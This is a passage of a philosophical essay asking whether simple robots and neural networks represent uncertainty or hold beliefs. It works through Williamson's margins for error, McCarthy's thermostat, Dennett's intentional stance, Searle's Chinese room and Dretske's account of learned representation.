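In one condition, Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks only on weak signals, then tested them on both weak and stronger ones. By the end of training, these networks resembled a "mean-oracle", a system that gets the average right but always assumes the same spread. That spread is a fixed margin, though it came from training rather than a designer's choice.

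The networks' training rewarded only accurate single estimates, so it did little to favor keeping a spread in usable form. The requirement to discard raw data is also strict. The interval robot keeps its turn count after calculating a range, and the range is still just as useful. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also looked for a weaker kind of representation, in which the distribution is easy to read even though other information remains, but they didn't find that consistently either.

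Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, took the opposite approach and built networks that output probability distributions. They compared the networks' confidence with people's confidence in judging a sound's location and pitch. People were less confident about sounds for which their estimates varied more, and their confidence tracked the networks' across conditions. This is good evidence that human confidence is sensitive to the uncertainty in a sound, but weaker evidence that people have probability distributions in their heads, because of model indeterminacy.

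Researchers have begun to run comparable tests on language models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) relies on the same logic as source invariance, because a probe trained on artificially produced uncertainty will work on real uncertainty only if the model represents the two similarly. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested probes that estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether the code it has written is correct. Probes trained on one set of programming tasks also worked on others, usually with some loss of accuracy, though for one model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, the loss was close to zero. So at least some of the information the probes detect isn't specific to one kind of task. But the model itself may not use this information, so functionality remains open.

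### Being reliable only within a margin

A system can have a margin of error without representing it. A ruler marked in millimetres is accurate to about half a millimetre, but nothing in the ruler represents that limit. After 100 turns, the tolerance robot's estimate of 62.8 m is about 3 cm too low. The 0.1 m in its program is separate from this error, and the designer could have chosen it without knowing how accurate the estimate was.

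The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that people are often in a similar position. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), he imagines someone looking at a distant clock with one hand and no marks. If the hand points to exactly 4:00 and the viewer can judge its position only to within five minutes, the most the viewer knows is that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. Williamson calls the five minutes a margin for error.

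The viewer is in a poor position to know that they know the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. If the hand were at 4:01, they could know at most that it was between 3:56 and 4:06, which doesn't rule out 4:06. So they have this knowledge only if the hand is at exactly 4:00. If the hand moves in steps of one minute, it could be in any of 11 positions for all they know. If these are equally likely, the probability that they know the time is in that range is 1/11. With steps of one second it is 1/601, so they can know this even though, on their own evidence, they almost certainly don't.

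In this example the width of the margin is fixed and known. Williamson notes that in real life people are also unsure how good their eyesight is. If, as far as they can tell, the margin is equally likely to be narrower or wider than it actually is, the probability that they know what they know is still at most one half.

Michael Cohen objects, in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (2023), that a margin for error describes what a person learns from one inexact look, not everything they know. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, had also accused Williamson of conflating distinct things. Cohen's point fits robots well. An engineer can measure a laser's accuracy and store "3 cm" in the program, so that the robot has both a margin and a representation of it. The representation can then become wrong, because the program will still contain "3 cm" if dust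 on the lens makes the laser accurate only to within 5 cm.

Pi raises a problem for Williamson's approach. The usual reason for a margin is that things could easily have been slightly different. If a clock's hand had been a little further round, the viewer might have formed the same belief and been wrong. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge* (2008), Anna Mahtani argues that this reasoning fails when the quantity is the same in all the similar situations. Pi is always the same, but someone who half-remembers it could easily have remembered a different number, so any margin has to come from their memory or method.

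### Can fixed bounds on pi pass?

The interval robot's bounds on pi never change, so they fail the test of sensitivity, and there is no variation to test for specificity or source invariance. The bounds do affect behaviour, but so does the tolerance robot's 0.1 m, so we can't distinguish a range of doubt from a tolerance by functionality alone. If an engineer raises the upper bound on pi to 3.20, the interval robot will answer "undetermined" for lines as far away as 64.0 m. Changing the tolerance to 0.2 m will likewise make the tolerance robot report "arrived" at lines up to twice as far from its estimate.

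A wet floor can help distinguish represented uncertainty from a built-in margin. Suppose an engineer programs the tolerance robot to accept any position within 0.4 m of the line when the floor is wet. Its margin now changes with the conditions, and it would also pass a test of source invariance if the engineer added the same rule for a worn wheel. But it accepts more positions when its estimate is less reliable. A robot that allowed for its uncertainty would accept fewer, like the inspector who allowed for the caliper's error.

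The probability robot's spread over pi is as fixed as the interval robot's bounds. On a wet floor, the extended versions of both robots widen their ranges for distance, and those ranges can pass the test of source invariance. Their figures for pi don't change, so a robot may represent uncertainty about where it is without giving any evidence that it represents uncertainty about pi.

This isn't because pi is constant, since uncertainty belongs to the observer and it is enough for the robot's information about pi to vary. One robot might calculate bounds of 3.1410 and 3.1428 with Archimedes' 96-sided polygons. It can store only two decimals, so it rounds them outwards to 3.14 and 3.15. Another robot might work backwards from a laser accurate to within 10 cm. A reading of 37.10 m from the wall puts its distance between 62.8 and 63.0 m, and dividing by 20 also gives 3.14 and 3.15.

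The two robots have the same bounds on pi for unrelated reasons, a small memory and a poor measurement. If one program could get its bounds either way, and in both cases withheld its answer and looked for better bounds, those bounds would be source-invariant. They would also be sensitive, because with room for four decimals the polygons would give an upper bound of 3.1428 and the answer would change to "not passed".

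A person's uncertainty about pi can also stay the same for a long time. Someone may remember "three point one four something" from school and keep that range for fifty years without thinking about it. But the range would shrink at once if a friend told them that the next digit was a 1. Nothing that happens on the track could shrink the interval robot's bounds. Even if its laser showed that pi was below 3.145, the robot would need a different program to use that fact.

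## What would make the robot's state a belief

The extended interval robot's range for distance may well represent uncertainty, but it doesn't follow that the robot believes or doubts anything. Proposed conditions for belief vary from ones that a thermostat meets to ones so strict that they rule out dogs.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a thermostat that leaves the heat as it is when the room is within a degree of the set temperature. He ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

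The thermostat's belief that the room is OK is a conclusion rather than a state of doubt, even though it covers a range of two degrees. The thermostat acts on it by leaving the heat alone. The tolerance robot's "arrived" is the same kind of conclusion.

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It is hardly useful for a simple thermostat, whose mechanism anyone can understand without it. McCarthy's own house gave a better example. When it was too hot upstairs, the upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, but both thermostats were sensible places to look. Similarly, if a robot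 with 3.1466 in its program gives wrong answers at several lines, an engineer could suspect a false belief about pi and search the program for the number.

Many sets of beliefs might fit one machine. McCarthy prefers a set that is consistent, changes sensibly with new observations, and explains the machine's behavior as a way of reaching its goals. If two sets explain the behavior equally well, he prefers the smaller one, so he would attribute no beliefs to a stone.

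By these criteria, the tolerance robot believes at most that it is near enough to the line or that it isn't. Nothing it does requires a belief about pi. The interval robot believes that it has travelled between 62.8 and 63.0 m, but it has no belief about whether it has passed the line at 62.9 m, so it answers "undetermined". In McCarthy's scheme, each sentence is either believed or not, so the probability robot's "50%" would be a full belief about a probability rather than a partial belief that it has passed the line.

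We could also say that the interval robot believes that it doesn't know, but the preference for fewer beliefs counts against this unless the robot uses that belief. McCarthy says that machines of the time rarely had beliefs about beliefs, though programs would need them to work out what they don't know and where to find it. A program that checks whether it has a piece of information, and asks for it if not, already has a simple form of introspection in McCarthy's sense.

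Searle objected that a thermostat's states mean something only to the people who use it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is also difficult to justify by McCarthy's own standard, which requires the ascription to give the same information about a machine as about a person. If we learn that a person believes the room is too cold, we can expect them to put on a sweater, complain, or change their mind after looking at a thermometer. We can't expect any of this from a thermostat, so saying that it believes the room is too cold gives us much less information.

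### What the intentional stance predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *True Believers* (1981) that a system has beliefs if and only if a great deal of its behaviour can be reliably predicted by taking the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Someone taking the design stance instead assumes that a system works as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing any physics.

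Dennett argues that this doesn't mean everything has beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we knew that already, so the beliefs add no predictive power. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* similarly requires an explanation in terms of thoughts and wants to bring out patterns that a chemical explanation would miss.

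The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need to attribute beliefs to people to predict what they do, so perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would overlook something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not understand what had happened unless they also saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

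The tolerance robot has no such pattern to miss. It compares the line with 62.8 m and reports "arrived" if the gap is at most 0.1 m, and that one rule predicts everything it does. Two ascriptions of belief also fit it equally well:

- It is sure that it is at 62.8 m, and anything within 0.1 m is good enough for it.
- It is unsure where it is between 62.7 and 62.9 m, and it reports "arrived" whenever it might be at the line.

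Both interpretations predict "arrived" for every line from 62.7 to 62.9 m and for no other. Dennett accepts that when two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. If so, there is no fact about whether the tolerance robot is unsure or just tolerates error. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless it is very short. The tolerance robot's behaviour allows two interpretations because, like a very short cryptogram, it provides too little evidence to rule one out.

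The interval and probability robots, as first built, are nearly as simple. Suppose the interval robot is then given a parcel, a laser, a routine for calculating pi with polygons, and a way to call a technician. Someone who knows only that it is unsure whether it has crossed the line, and that dropping a parcel short is expensive, can predict that it will hold on to the parcel and try to find out. If dust covers the laser, they will expect it to try something else. From the design stance, they would need to know a separate rule for each case, so ascribing uncertainty starts to help predict what the robot will do.

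What the robot's states are about also becomes more definite as the robot gets more complex. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat also had an eye that could recognize shivering people, and knew enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, it would be hard to use for anything except heating. Dennett thinks there is no single point at which such a device starts to have real beliefs, only differences of degree.

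The interval robot's calculation is easy to reuse for other tasks. Twenty litres of fuel at between $3.14 and $3.15 a litre cost between $62.80 and $63.00, and the same program could answer "undetermined" if asked whether the bill has reached $62.90. A robot that calculated its bounds from polygons and checked them against a laser would be poorly suited to this task.

### Causes, effects and dispositions

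The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causes and effects that functionalists often treat as typical of belief. The interval robot's range for distance fits them better than its bounds on pi do.

| What is typical of a belief | Range for distance, 62.8 to 63.0 m | Bounds on pi, 3.14 and 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| It can come from other beliefs by inference | The program calculates it from the turns and the bounds on pi | An engineer typed them in |
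| It can come from perception | The robot's turn counter supplies part of it | No sensor affects them |
| Together with a desire, it leads to action | Only if the robot has a task, such as delivering a parcel | Only through the range for distance |
| It leads to sincere statements | "Undetermined", "passed" or "not passed" | The program has no reply to questions about pi |

The tolerance robot's 62.8 m has similar causes, so it might count as a very simple belief about position. Its 0.1 m margin does not count as one, because nothing the robot calculates or senses could be evidence for it. The probability robot's percentage comes from inference, but the robot does not use it after reporting it.

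Dispositionalists consider only a belief's effects. They hold that someone believes it will rain if they are disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, as if it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan in the United States and behaves exactly as people do. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines even if he has nothing like a brain in his head.

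This approach makes the tolerance robot harder to dismiss, because it acts as if pi lay between 3.14 and 3.15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although no instruction tells it to. If people can have beliefs in this way, without storing a matching sentence, we can't rule out that the robot has a belief about pi just because the bounds are missing from its memory. But the robot acts this way only when an engineer changes the value it uses for pi. A person who believed that pi lay between 3.14 and 3.15 would also use this in other calculations, and would object if someone claimed that pi was 3.2.

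The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised a problem for defining beliefs by behaviour alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. The same goes for doubt. Suppose two interval robots have the same range and choose by the worst case, but one loses $9 for dropping a parcel short and $1 for driving on, while the other loses $1 for dropping it short and $9 for driving on. At the same line, the first robot will drive on and the second will drop its parcel, so no single action amounts to being unsure.

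Many dispositionalists therefore no longer define belief by outward behaviour alone. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, adds dispositions to think and to feel. A Muscovite in 1937 who silently condemns Stalin's purges believes they are wrong, even if nobody else could tell. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing something is rather like having a personality trait, because a person can fit the profile of dispositions well, poorly or somewhere in between.

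The interval robot partly fits the profile of someone unsure whether they have crossed the line. It withholds an answer until a better range settles the matter, but it feels no hesitation and, as first built, never looks for a better range. Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case, in which no hidden fact would settle whether the robot is unsure. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, which criticizes this account, Moore (2023) mentions a different kind of unclear case, in which someone feels a few drops of water and does not know whether that counts as rain. A robot with its front wheel over the line and its back wheel behind it would raise that problem even if it knew its position exactly.

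### Knowing that one was wrong

Donald Davidson's condition is much stricter. In *Rational Animals*, he argues that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be false. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. They could stop believing in the coin without being surprised. To be surprised, they have to notice the contrast between what they believed and what they now see. Davidson thinks anyone who has beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

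Davidson also thinks that the contrast between belief and truth depends on language, because people who talk to each other about an object learn to distinguish the object from their views of it. He draws an analogy with a person bolted to the ground, who could tell only the direction of many objects but could work out their distance if able to move and compare two lines of sight. Davidson suggests that it similarly takes two speakers to determine what is objectively the case, but he admits to not knowing how to show that language is the only way to arrive at the contrast between belief and truth.

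None of the three robots meets this condition. The interval robot comes closest when its wheel and laser ranges don't overlap and it widens or discards one of them. Davidson would not consider this enough, since a creature can learn and adjust its behaviour without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. An engineer could also make the robot record "the wheel range was wrong", but that record is a belief about a belief only if the wheel range was already a belief.

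In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Adina Roskies objects that no reading of "the concept of belief" makes the argument work. She points out that children of two and three readily say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", but don't show an understanding of false beliefs in the standard tests until about four. If having beliefs required that understanding, these children would have none. A weaker reading requires only that a creature appreciate that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be, and infants seem to manage this before they can talk. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies two toys going behind a screen. When the screen came down, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations.

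On Roskies's account, to be surprised a baby needs only to compare the scene with what it expected and trust its senses over the expectation. This argument is effective against Davidson's claim that belief requires language, but it also makes it easier for machines to count as having beliefs. A robot that predicts a laser reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects its position goes through the same steps. Davidson could reply that babies and robots are startled rather than surprised, and how long a baby looks doesn't show which it is.

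### Rosa's two kinds of uncertainty

Rosa asks directly what would make a machine uncertain and finds two kinds of uncertainty that it could have.

Probabilistic uncertainty is a degree of confidence short of certainty. A medical program could have it by storing the claim that a patient has a disease together with the number 0.9, but the number must also have the right effects. If a doctor asks how likely it is that the patient is free of the disease, the program should answer 10%, not 100%, because nobody is unsure of something while being certain of its opposite.

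Categorical uncertainty doesn't require degrees of confidence. The medical program might take the question "Does this patient have the disease?", search its records for a proof either way, find none, and keep the question in its model of the world. Rosa supports this with the case of Maria, a pupil who knows that there are eight planets but has heard only of Earth. When her teacher asks which planet is the largest, Maria understands the question and is uncertain about the answer, but she can't have any confidence that it is Jupiter, because she has no concept of Jupiter. In such a case, the uncertainty is an attitude to the question rather than a set of attitudes to the possible answers.

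Rosa's own case is even stronger than this, because Maria hasn't yet learned that Earth is one of the planets either.

As first built, the interval robot prints "undetermined" and stops, so the word is just the name of a result, like an error message. The output resembles categorical uncertainty because the robot has a question and no degrees of confidence. But to meet Rosa's conditions, the robot would have to keep the question open and act on it, for example by holding back the parcel and testing the line again after each new reading.

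Both kinds of uncertainty can be explicit or implicit. If a program stores probabilities of 0.9 for one claim and 0.8 for another, and treats the claims as independent, the probability that both are true is 0.72. Rosa calls the program implicitly uncertain about the pair before it calculates this number and explicitly uncertain afterward. Similarly, a program can have an explicit doubt and an implicit answer if it still treats a question as open but could settle it without new information or new code.

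The distinction between explicit and implicit answers separates some of the interval robot's doubts. If the robot has the polygon routine but hasn't run it, it is explicitly uncertain whether it has passed the line but implicitly has the answer. If it needs a laser reading, it doesn't have the answer even implicitly, because the reading would be new information. After 100 turns forward and 100 turns back, only a program that rewrites the sum could establish that the robot is at the start, so a robot without such a program has no implicit answer.

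Rosa finds another form of uncertainty in neural networks. Suppose a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals classes some bears as mammals but gives neither answer for others. Rosa calls the whole network uncertain whether all bears are mammals, although no single number in it represents that doubt. This is possible only if the network has an output that means "neither". The interval robot has such an output, but the tolerance robot doesn't, so it can't leave a question open in this way. The question must also be one the network is meant to answer. A network that sorts animals isn't uncertain about where its user lives just because it lacks that information.

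Rosa says the network's general doubt causes it to be unsure about particular bears, and so has an effect typical of uncertainty. It isn't clear that the general doubt causes this. It seems to consist in the network's failure to classify some of the bears, and nothing can cause what it consists in.

### An unsure part in a robot that acts sure

Suppose the interval robot stores its distance from the start as the range [62.8, 63.0] m, but its steering program always uses the midpoint, 62.9 m. It has to turn at a doorway 64.9 m from the start, so it drives another 2 m and turns. Because it is really at 62.83 m, it turns 7 cm too early. It would have done the same with a range of [62.0, 63.8] m, which has the same midpoint. The robot as a whole drives as if it knew exactly where it was, even though one part of it appears to be unsure.

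Rosa gives two similar cases. In one, a program gives a probability of 0.96 that Quentin will make a new movie, but it is programmed to state anything above 0.95 as fact, so it prints "Quentin will make a new movie". In the other, a neural network assigns 85% confidence to a claim, and the larger system containing it treats everything above 80% as true, even in its further reasoning.

We can describe such systems in two ways. What Rosa calls the First Solution is that the system isn't uncertain at all, because the state in the part doesn't function as uncertainty in the whole system. The Second Solution is that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty. This view is attractive because it lets us criticize the steering program for disregarding the robot's doubts, which we couldn't do if the robot had none.

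Rosa still prefers the First Solution, for three reasons.

- A system can have several parts that disagree. If the wheel program can't tell whether the robot has passed the line, but the laser program answers "not passed" and the robot always gives the laser priority, it would be odd to call the robot unsure. Anyone who holds that doubts in a part carry over to the whole has to explain why they don't do so here.
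- Some networks jump to conclusions. One might output "rain" whenever its total input, which registers the probability of rain, reaches 0.6. It seems right to call this network overconfident. But if the film program ignores a doubt of its own, it is hard to see why the network doesn't ignore one too.
- The First Solution treats all these cases alike and so is simpler.

The first two reasons rest on the lack of a criterion, which someone might yet supply. Losing the criticism also matters less than it seems, because we can still fault the steering program for ignoring possibilities that the robot's information leaves open, whether or not the robot itself is unsure.

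A more serious problem is that a system can act on its best guess without acting as if it were certain. A driver in fog has to steer somewhere, and will probably steer by the middle of where the road might be. But they show their doubt by slowing down, and they slow down more as the fog gets thicker. So we should ask whether the width of the interval robot's range affects what the robot does. If the range could be two metres wide without affecting the robot's speed, its readings or its handling of the parcel, Rosa seems right that the robot isn't unsure of its position. The two numbers are then a record that an engineer can read. If the robot steers by the midpoint but holds back the parcel until its range is narrower, the range functions as uncertainty in delivering the parcel but not in steering, and a single verdict on the whole robot would hide that difference.

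Probabilities allow a similar test. With the line at 62.801 m, the probability robot assigns a 99.5% probability to having crossed it and drops its parcel, as a robot with no doubt would. But if the cost of dropping the parcel short rose from $9 to $999, the robot would require a probability above 99.9%, so it would drive on. The remaining 0.5% therefore affects what the robot would do. In Rosa's film program, which has a fixed limit of 0.95, the remaining 4% has no effect on what the program prints, whatever a mistake would cost.

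### Belief without credence, and credence without belief

According to the Lockean thesis, named after the philosopher John Locke, to believe something is simply to have a credence in it above some threshold, such as 0.95. By this standard, the probability robot believes that it has passed a line at 62.805 m, because it gives that a probability of 97.5%, but it has no belief either way about whether it has passed the line at 62.9 m.

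The thesis faces the lottery paradox, which the robot's range can illustrate. The 20 cm between 62.8 and 63.0 m can be divided into 100 strips, each 2 mm wide. The robot gives a probability of 99% to not being in the first strip, so under the thesis it believes that it isn't there. It believes the same of every other strip. If it may combine these beliefs, it can conclude that it is in none of the strips, which contradicts its belief, held with a credence of 1, that it is in one of them.

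A higher threshold doesn't help for long. At 0.999 the robot avoids the contradiction with 100 strips but not with 2,000. Only a threshold of 1 is safe against every finite division. The probability robot would then believe that it is between 62.8 and 63.0 m, along with whatever follows from this, and nothing else about its position. Those are the interval robot's beliefs. (With a perfectly even spread over infinitely many points, each single point has probability 0, so the puzzle would return even at a threshold of 1.)

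Defenders of the Lockean thesis, such as the philosopher Richard Foley, instead give up the rule that people may always combine their beliefs. An author can reasonably believe every sentence in a long book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. This is plausible, but it makes beliefs less useful as premises. A robot that planned its route from 100 beliefs about strips would need the probabilities again to keep track of how the small risks add up.

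Lotteries also suggest that people can have a high credence in something without believing it. A ticket holder may think her ticket will very probably lose, yet not believe that it will, because she still regards the result as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such cases raise the question of whether belief and credence are distinct attitudes, and whether one is more basic than the other.

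The interval robot may have beliefs without credences. It treats "between 62.8 and 63.0 m" as settled and "past 62.9 m" as open, with no degrees of confidence in between. It treats a bound as true until something goes wrong, such as its laser contradicting its wheel, and then it can discard the bound. People treat most of their beliefs this way. A defender of the Lockean thesis could
 reply that the robot has a credence of 1 in its bounds, but standard updating on evidence can't lower a credence of 1, as the robot at the door showed.

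Even so, bounds can support a simple ranking. Rosa counts a system as having some probabilistic uncertainty about a claim if it is more confident of one thing than another, even without numbers. An engineer could program the interval robot to rank "I have gone at least 62.8 m" above "I have gone at least 62.9 m", and that above "I have gone at least 63.1 m". The robot would then have three levels of confidence: settled, open and ruled out. It could infer that passing a line at 62.98 m means passing one at 62.82 m, but it could not calculate how much more likely it was to have passed the nearer line.

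## Whether a programmed state can have meaning for the machine itself

A sceptic can grant everything the interval robot does, including holding back its parcel and taking a laser reading, and still deny that it is unsure of anything, because somebody programmed it to do all that. Behind the phrase "only programmed" is an argument with three premises:

1. The designer chose the robot's margin and what it stands for.
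2. If someone else's choice fixes what a state stands for, the state has only derived content, like the marks on a ruler.
3. Believing or doubting something takes content of one's own, which philosophers call original or intrinsic.

It follows that the robot has no beliefs or doubts, about pi or anything else.

The first premise combines two choices. An engineer chose the numbers 3.14 and 3.15, and also chose that they would stand for pi. The choice of numbers alone gives little reason to deny that the state has meaning for the robot. A teacher chooses which figure a pupil learns, but the belief that pi is about 3.14 is still the pupil's own, because the pupil knows what a circle is and can use the figure, check it or reject it. The interval robot had no such knowledge or abilities to start with, and its engineer supplied both the figures and their subject.

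### Searle's room

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program can supply original content. He imagines being locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and an English rule book that matches symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in symbols they call questions, and he passes back symbols they call answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

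Some critics replied that a robot would be different, because a camera and motors would connect its symbols to the world. Searle answered by putting the man inside the robot. Some of his symbols come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only follows rules. We could put a clerk inside the interval robot in the same way. The clerk receives a mark from the turn counter, finds it in a table and hands out the card next to it, which reads "undetermined". The clerk needn't know that the marks are numbers, let alone that they concern metres.

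Searle also asks what it would take for McCarthy's thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall," to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would have to be capable of being true or false, strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or hesitant. The probability robot can imitate strength and weakness with its percentages, but for Searle those are more symbols, with no more meaning for the machine than the 3.14. He holds that people say a thermostat perceives a change in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that whatever content a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. He openly asserts, without argument, that any theory that gives the thermostat beliefs must be false.

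Searle concludes only that running a program is not enough by itself to produce thought. He holds that brains are machines and that they think, and he leaves open whether Martians with a different chemistry could think too. The argument still has supporters. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), an essay published two months after Searle's death, uses it to distinguish AI computation from human thought.

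An obvious reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rule book, so that the whole system is inside him, and still understand no Chinese. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the philosopher Ned Block objects that the man would then be an English speaker who unknowingly runs a system that understands Chinese.

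The memorizing reply works less well against the robot, because the clerk can learn the table by heart but the track, the wheel and the wall remain outside the clerk's head. If what a state means depends partly on its connections with such things, we can infer little about the robot's states from the clerk's ignorance. Searle points out that anyone who says this has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. That seems right, and many people are happy to make that concession.

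According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the philosopher Fred Dretske accepts Searle's point about the Chinese room and asks what a builder would have to add for a machine to have thoughts. The answer can't include how other people interpret the machine, because that would explain its thoughts by appealing to theirs. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient has the same problem.

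### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett agrees that simple machines have only derived content, and illustrates this with the "two-bitser", a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a certain physical state. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, and this counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

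Now someone ships the device to Panama. Quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were made from the same metal stock as US quarters, so a vending machine can't tell them apart. If a Panamanian bottler picks the device to detect quarter-balboas, Q means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and a US quarter becomes a kind of slug, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett says that if the device ended up in Panama by accident, Q would mean nothing at first.

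Dennett then challenges the sceptic by imagining someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their capsule. The robot has to find energy, foresee dangers, make its own plans and bargain with other robots, one of which might talk it out of its mission. Anyone who denies original content to all artefacts has to say that this robot only seems to plan. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals, including humans, as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's content is derived because it was built to serve the sleeper, ours is derived too, so either people have no beliefs or derived content is enough for belief.

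Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that Dennett's argument relies on a disputed claim in biology. For the content of our mental states to derive from natural selection, selection has to explain, at least in part, why we have the traits we have. Elliott Sober thinks it doesn't. Suppose a mother has a useful new trait, one of her offspring inherits it, and the other doesn't and dies. The survivor has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if its sibling had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection over many generations helps explain traits, since it affects which further changes can build up. Nanay claims only that Dennett's argument requires Neander's view to be right, and doesn't try to settle the dispute.

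The marks on a ruler get their meaning from people's intentions, but natural selection has no intentions, as Dennett accepts, so the brain's content doesn't derive from any earlier meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines original content as content that doesn't derive from other content. By that definition, evolved content is original even though it has a history. Dennett's comparison therefore fails to show that people are like the two-bitser. But if a process that involves nobody's intentions can give a brain original content, a similar process might do the same for a robot.

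### A margin that nobody chose

Learning is the most obvious way a machine's states could come to have meaning for the machine itself. According to Nanay, the standard reply to Searle is to deny that the content of computers is derived. Nanay finds this reply increasingly promising because some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without relying on built-in routines for them.

Suppose the robot makes 39 practice trips of 100 turns each. It measures the length of each trip with its laser and stores the lowest and highest results, say 62.81 and 62.85 m. If conditions stay the same, the next reading has a one in 20 chance of falling outside this range, because each of the 40 readings has the same chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. With 199 practice trips, the chance would be one in 100. The engineer can choose how often the range will miss by choosing the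 number of trips, but the limits themselves come from the robot's measurements.

Even so, the sceptic can keep most of the first premise. Although the robot learned the numbers, the engineer still determined what they represent, by deciding that the robot would store these readings, use them as bounds on its position, and withhold its answer if the line fell between them.

### Dretske: what learning recruits

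Dretske explains what else learning would have to do, and his theory starts with indication. One state indicates another if, under certain background conditions, the probability of the second given the first is 1. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if it rings only when someone is there. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate this if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them.

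Indication can't be false, so it isn't yet representation. A state comes to represent something when learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Some state in its brain occurs only when the light is on, and at first has no connection with pressing the bar. Training links the state to pressing the bar, which gives it the function of indicating the light. If the state later occurs in the dark, it misrepresents. Misrepresentation matters because, according to Dretske (quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*), only a system that can get things wrong has something close to meaning when it gets them right.

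In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) also distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes just before its effect, as the light comes before the rat's press. A structuring cause is what made the trigger have that effect, here the training.

With a hand-set margin, the engineer is the structuring cause. "Undetermined" appears when the line lies between the bounds because the engineer knew what the bounds meant and wrote the program accordingly. Their meaning plays no part in the robot's own history. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, since symbols are information only if they matter to whatever is manipulating them. In a 1985 lecture quoted by Beckermann, he treated dogs that sniff out marijuana the same way, saying that both dogs and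 machines respond to meaningful signs but the meaning doesn't explain what they do. Under his later theory, meaning can explain what the dogs do, provided that they learned the response.

The range from the 39 practice trips fails the same test, because the engineer linked it to the robot's answers. To meet Dretske's condition, a robot would have to learn the link itself. Suppose a signal inside it rises when the floor is wet or the wheel is worn, but doesn't control anything. A laser reading costs the robot 10 cents, and dropping the parcel short costs $9. At first the robot takes readings at random, and a learning program strengthens whatever saves money. After a few hundred trips, a high signal makes the robot take a reading. The signal has gained this control because it tended to be high when the robot's position estimates were bad, and no engineer decided what a high signal would mean.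 Dretske thought an artefact could acquire original content in this way, though it could not have any when it was first made.

The engineer chose the $9 and the 10 cents, just as a psychologist training a rat chooses what earns it food. Nobody concludes from the psychologist's choice that the rat's states belong to the psychologist.

The theory requires that the probability of a bad estimate, given a high signal, be exactly 1. The signal will sometimes rise on a floor that turns out to be safe, so strictly it indicates nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also asks when learning ends and error becomes possible, since nothing clearly marks that point. This is less of a problem for robots than for rats, because engineers often train a network and then freeze its settings, which gives learning a fairly clear end. The problem would return for a robot that went on learning.

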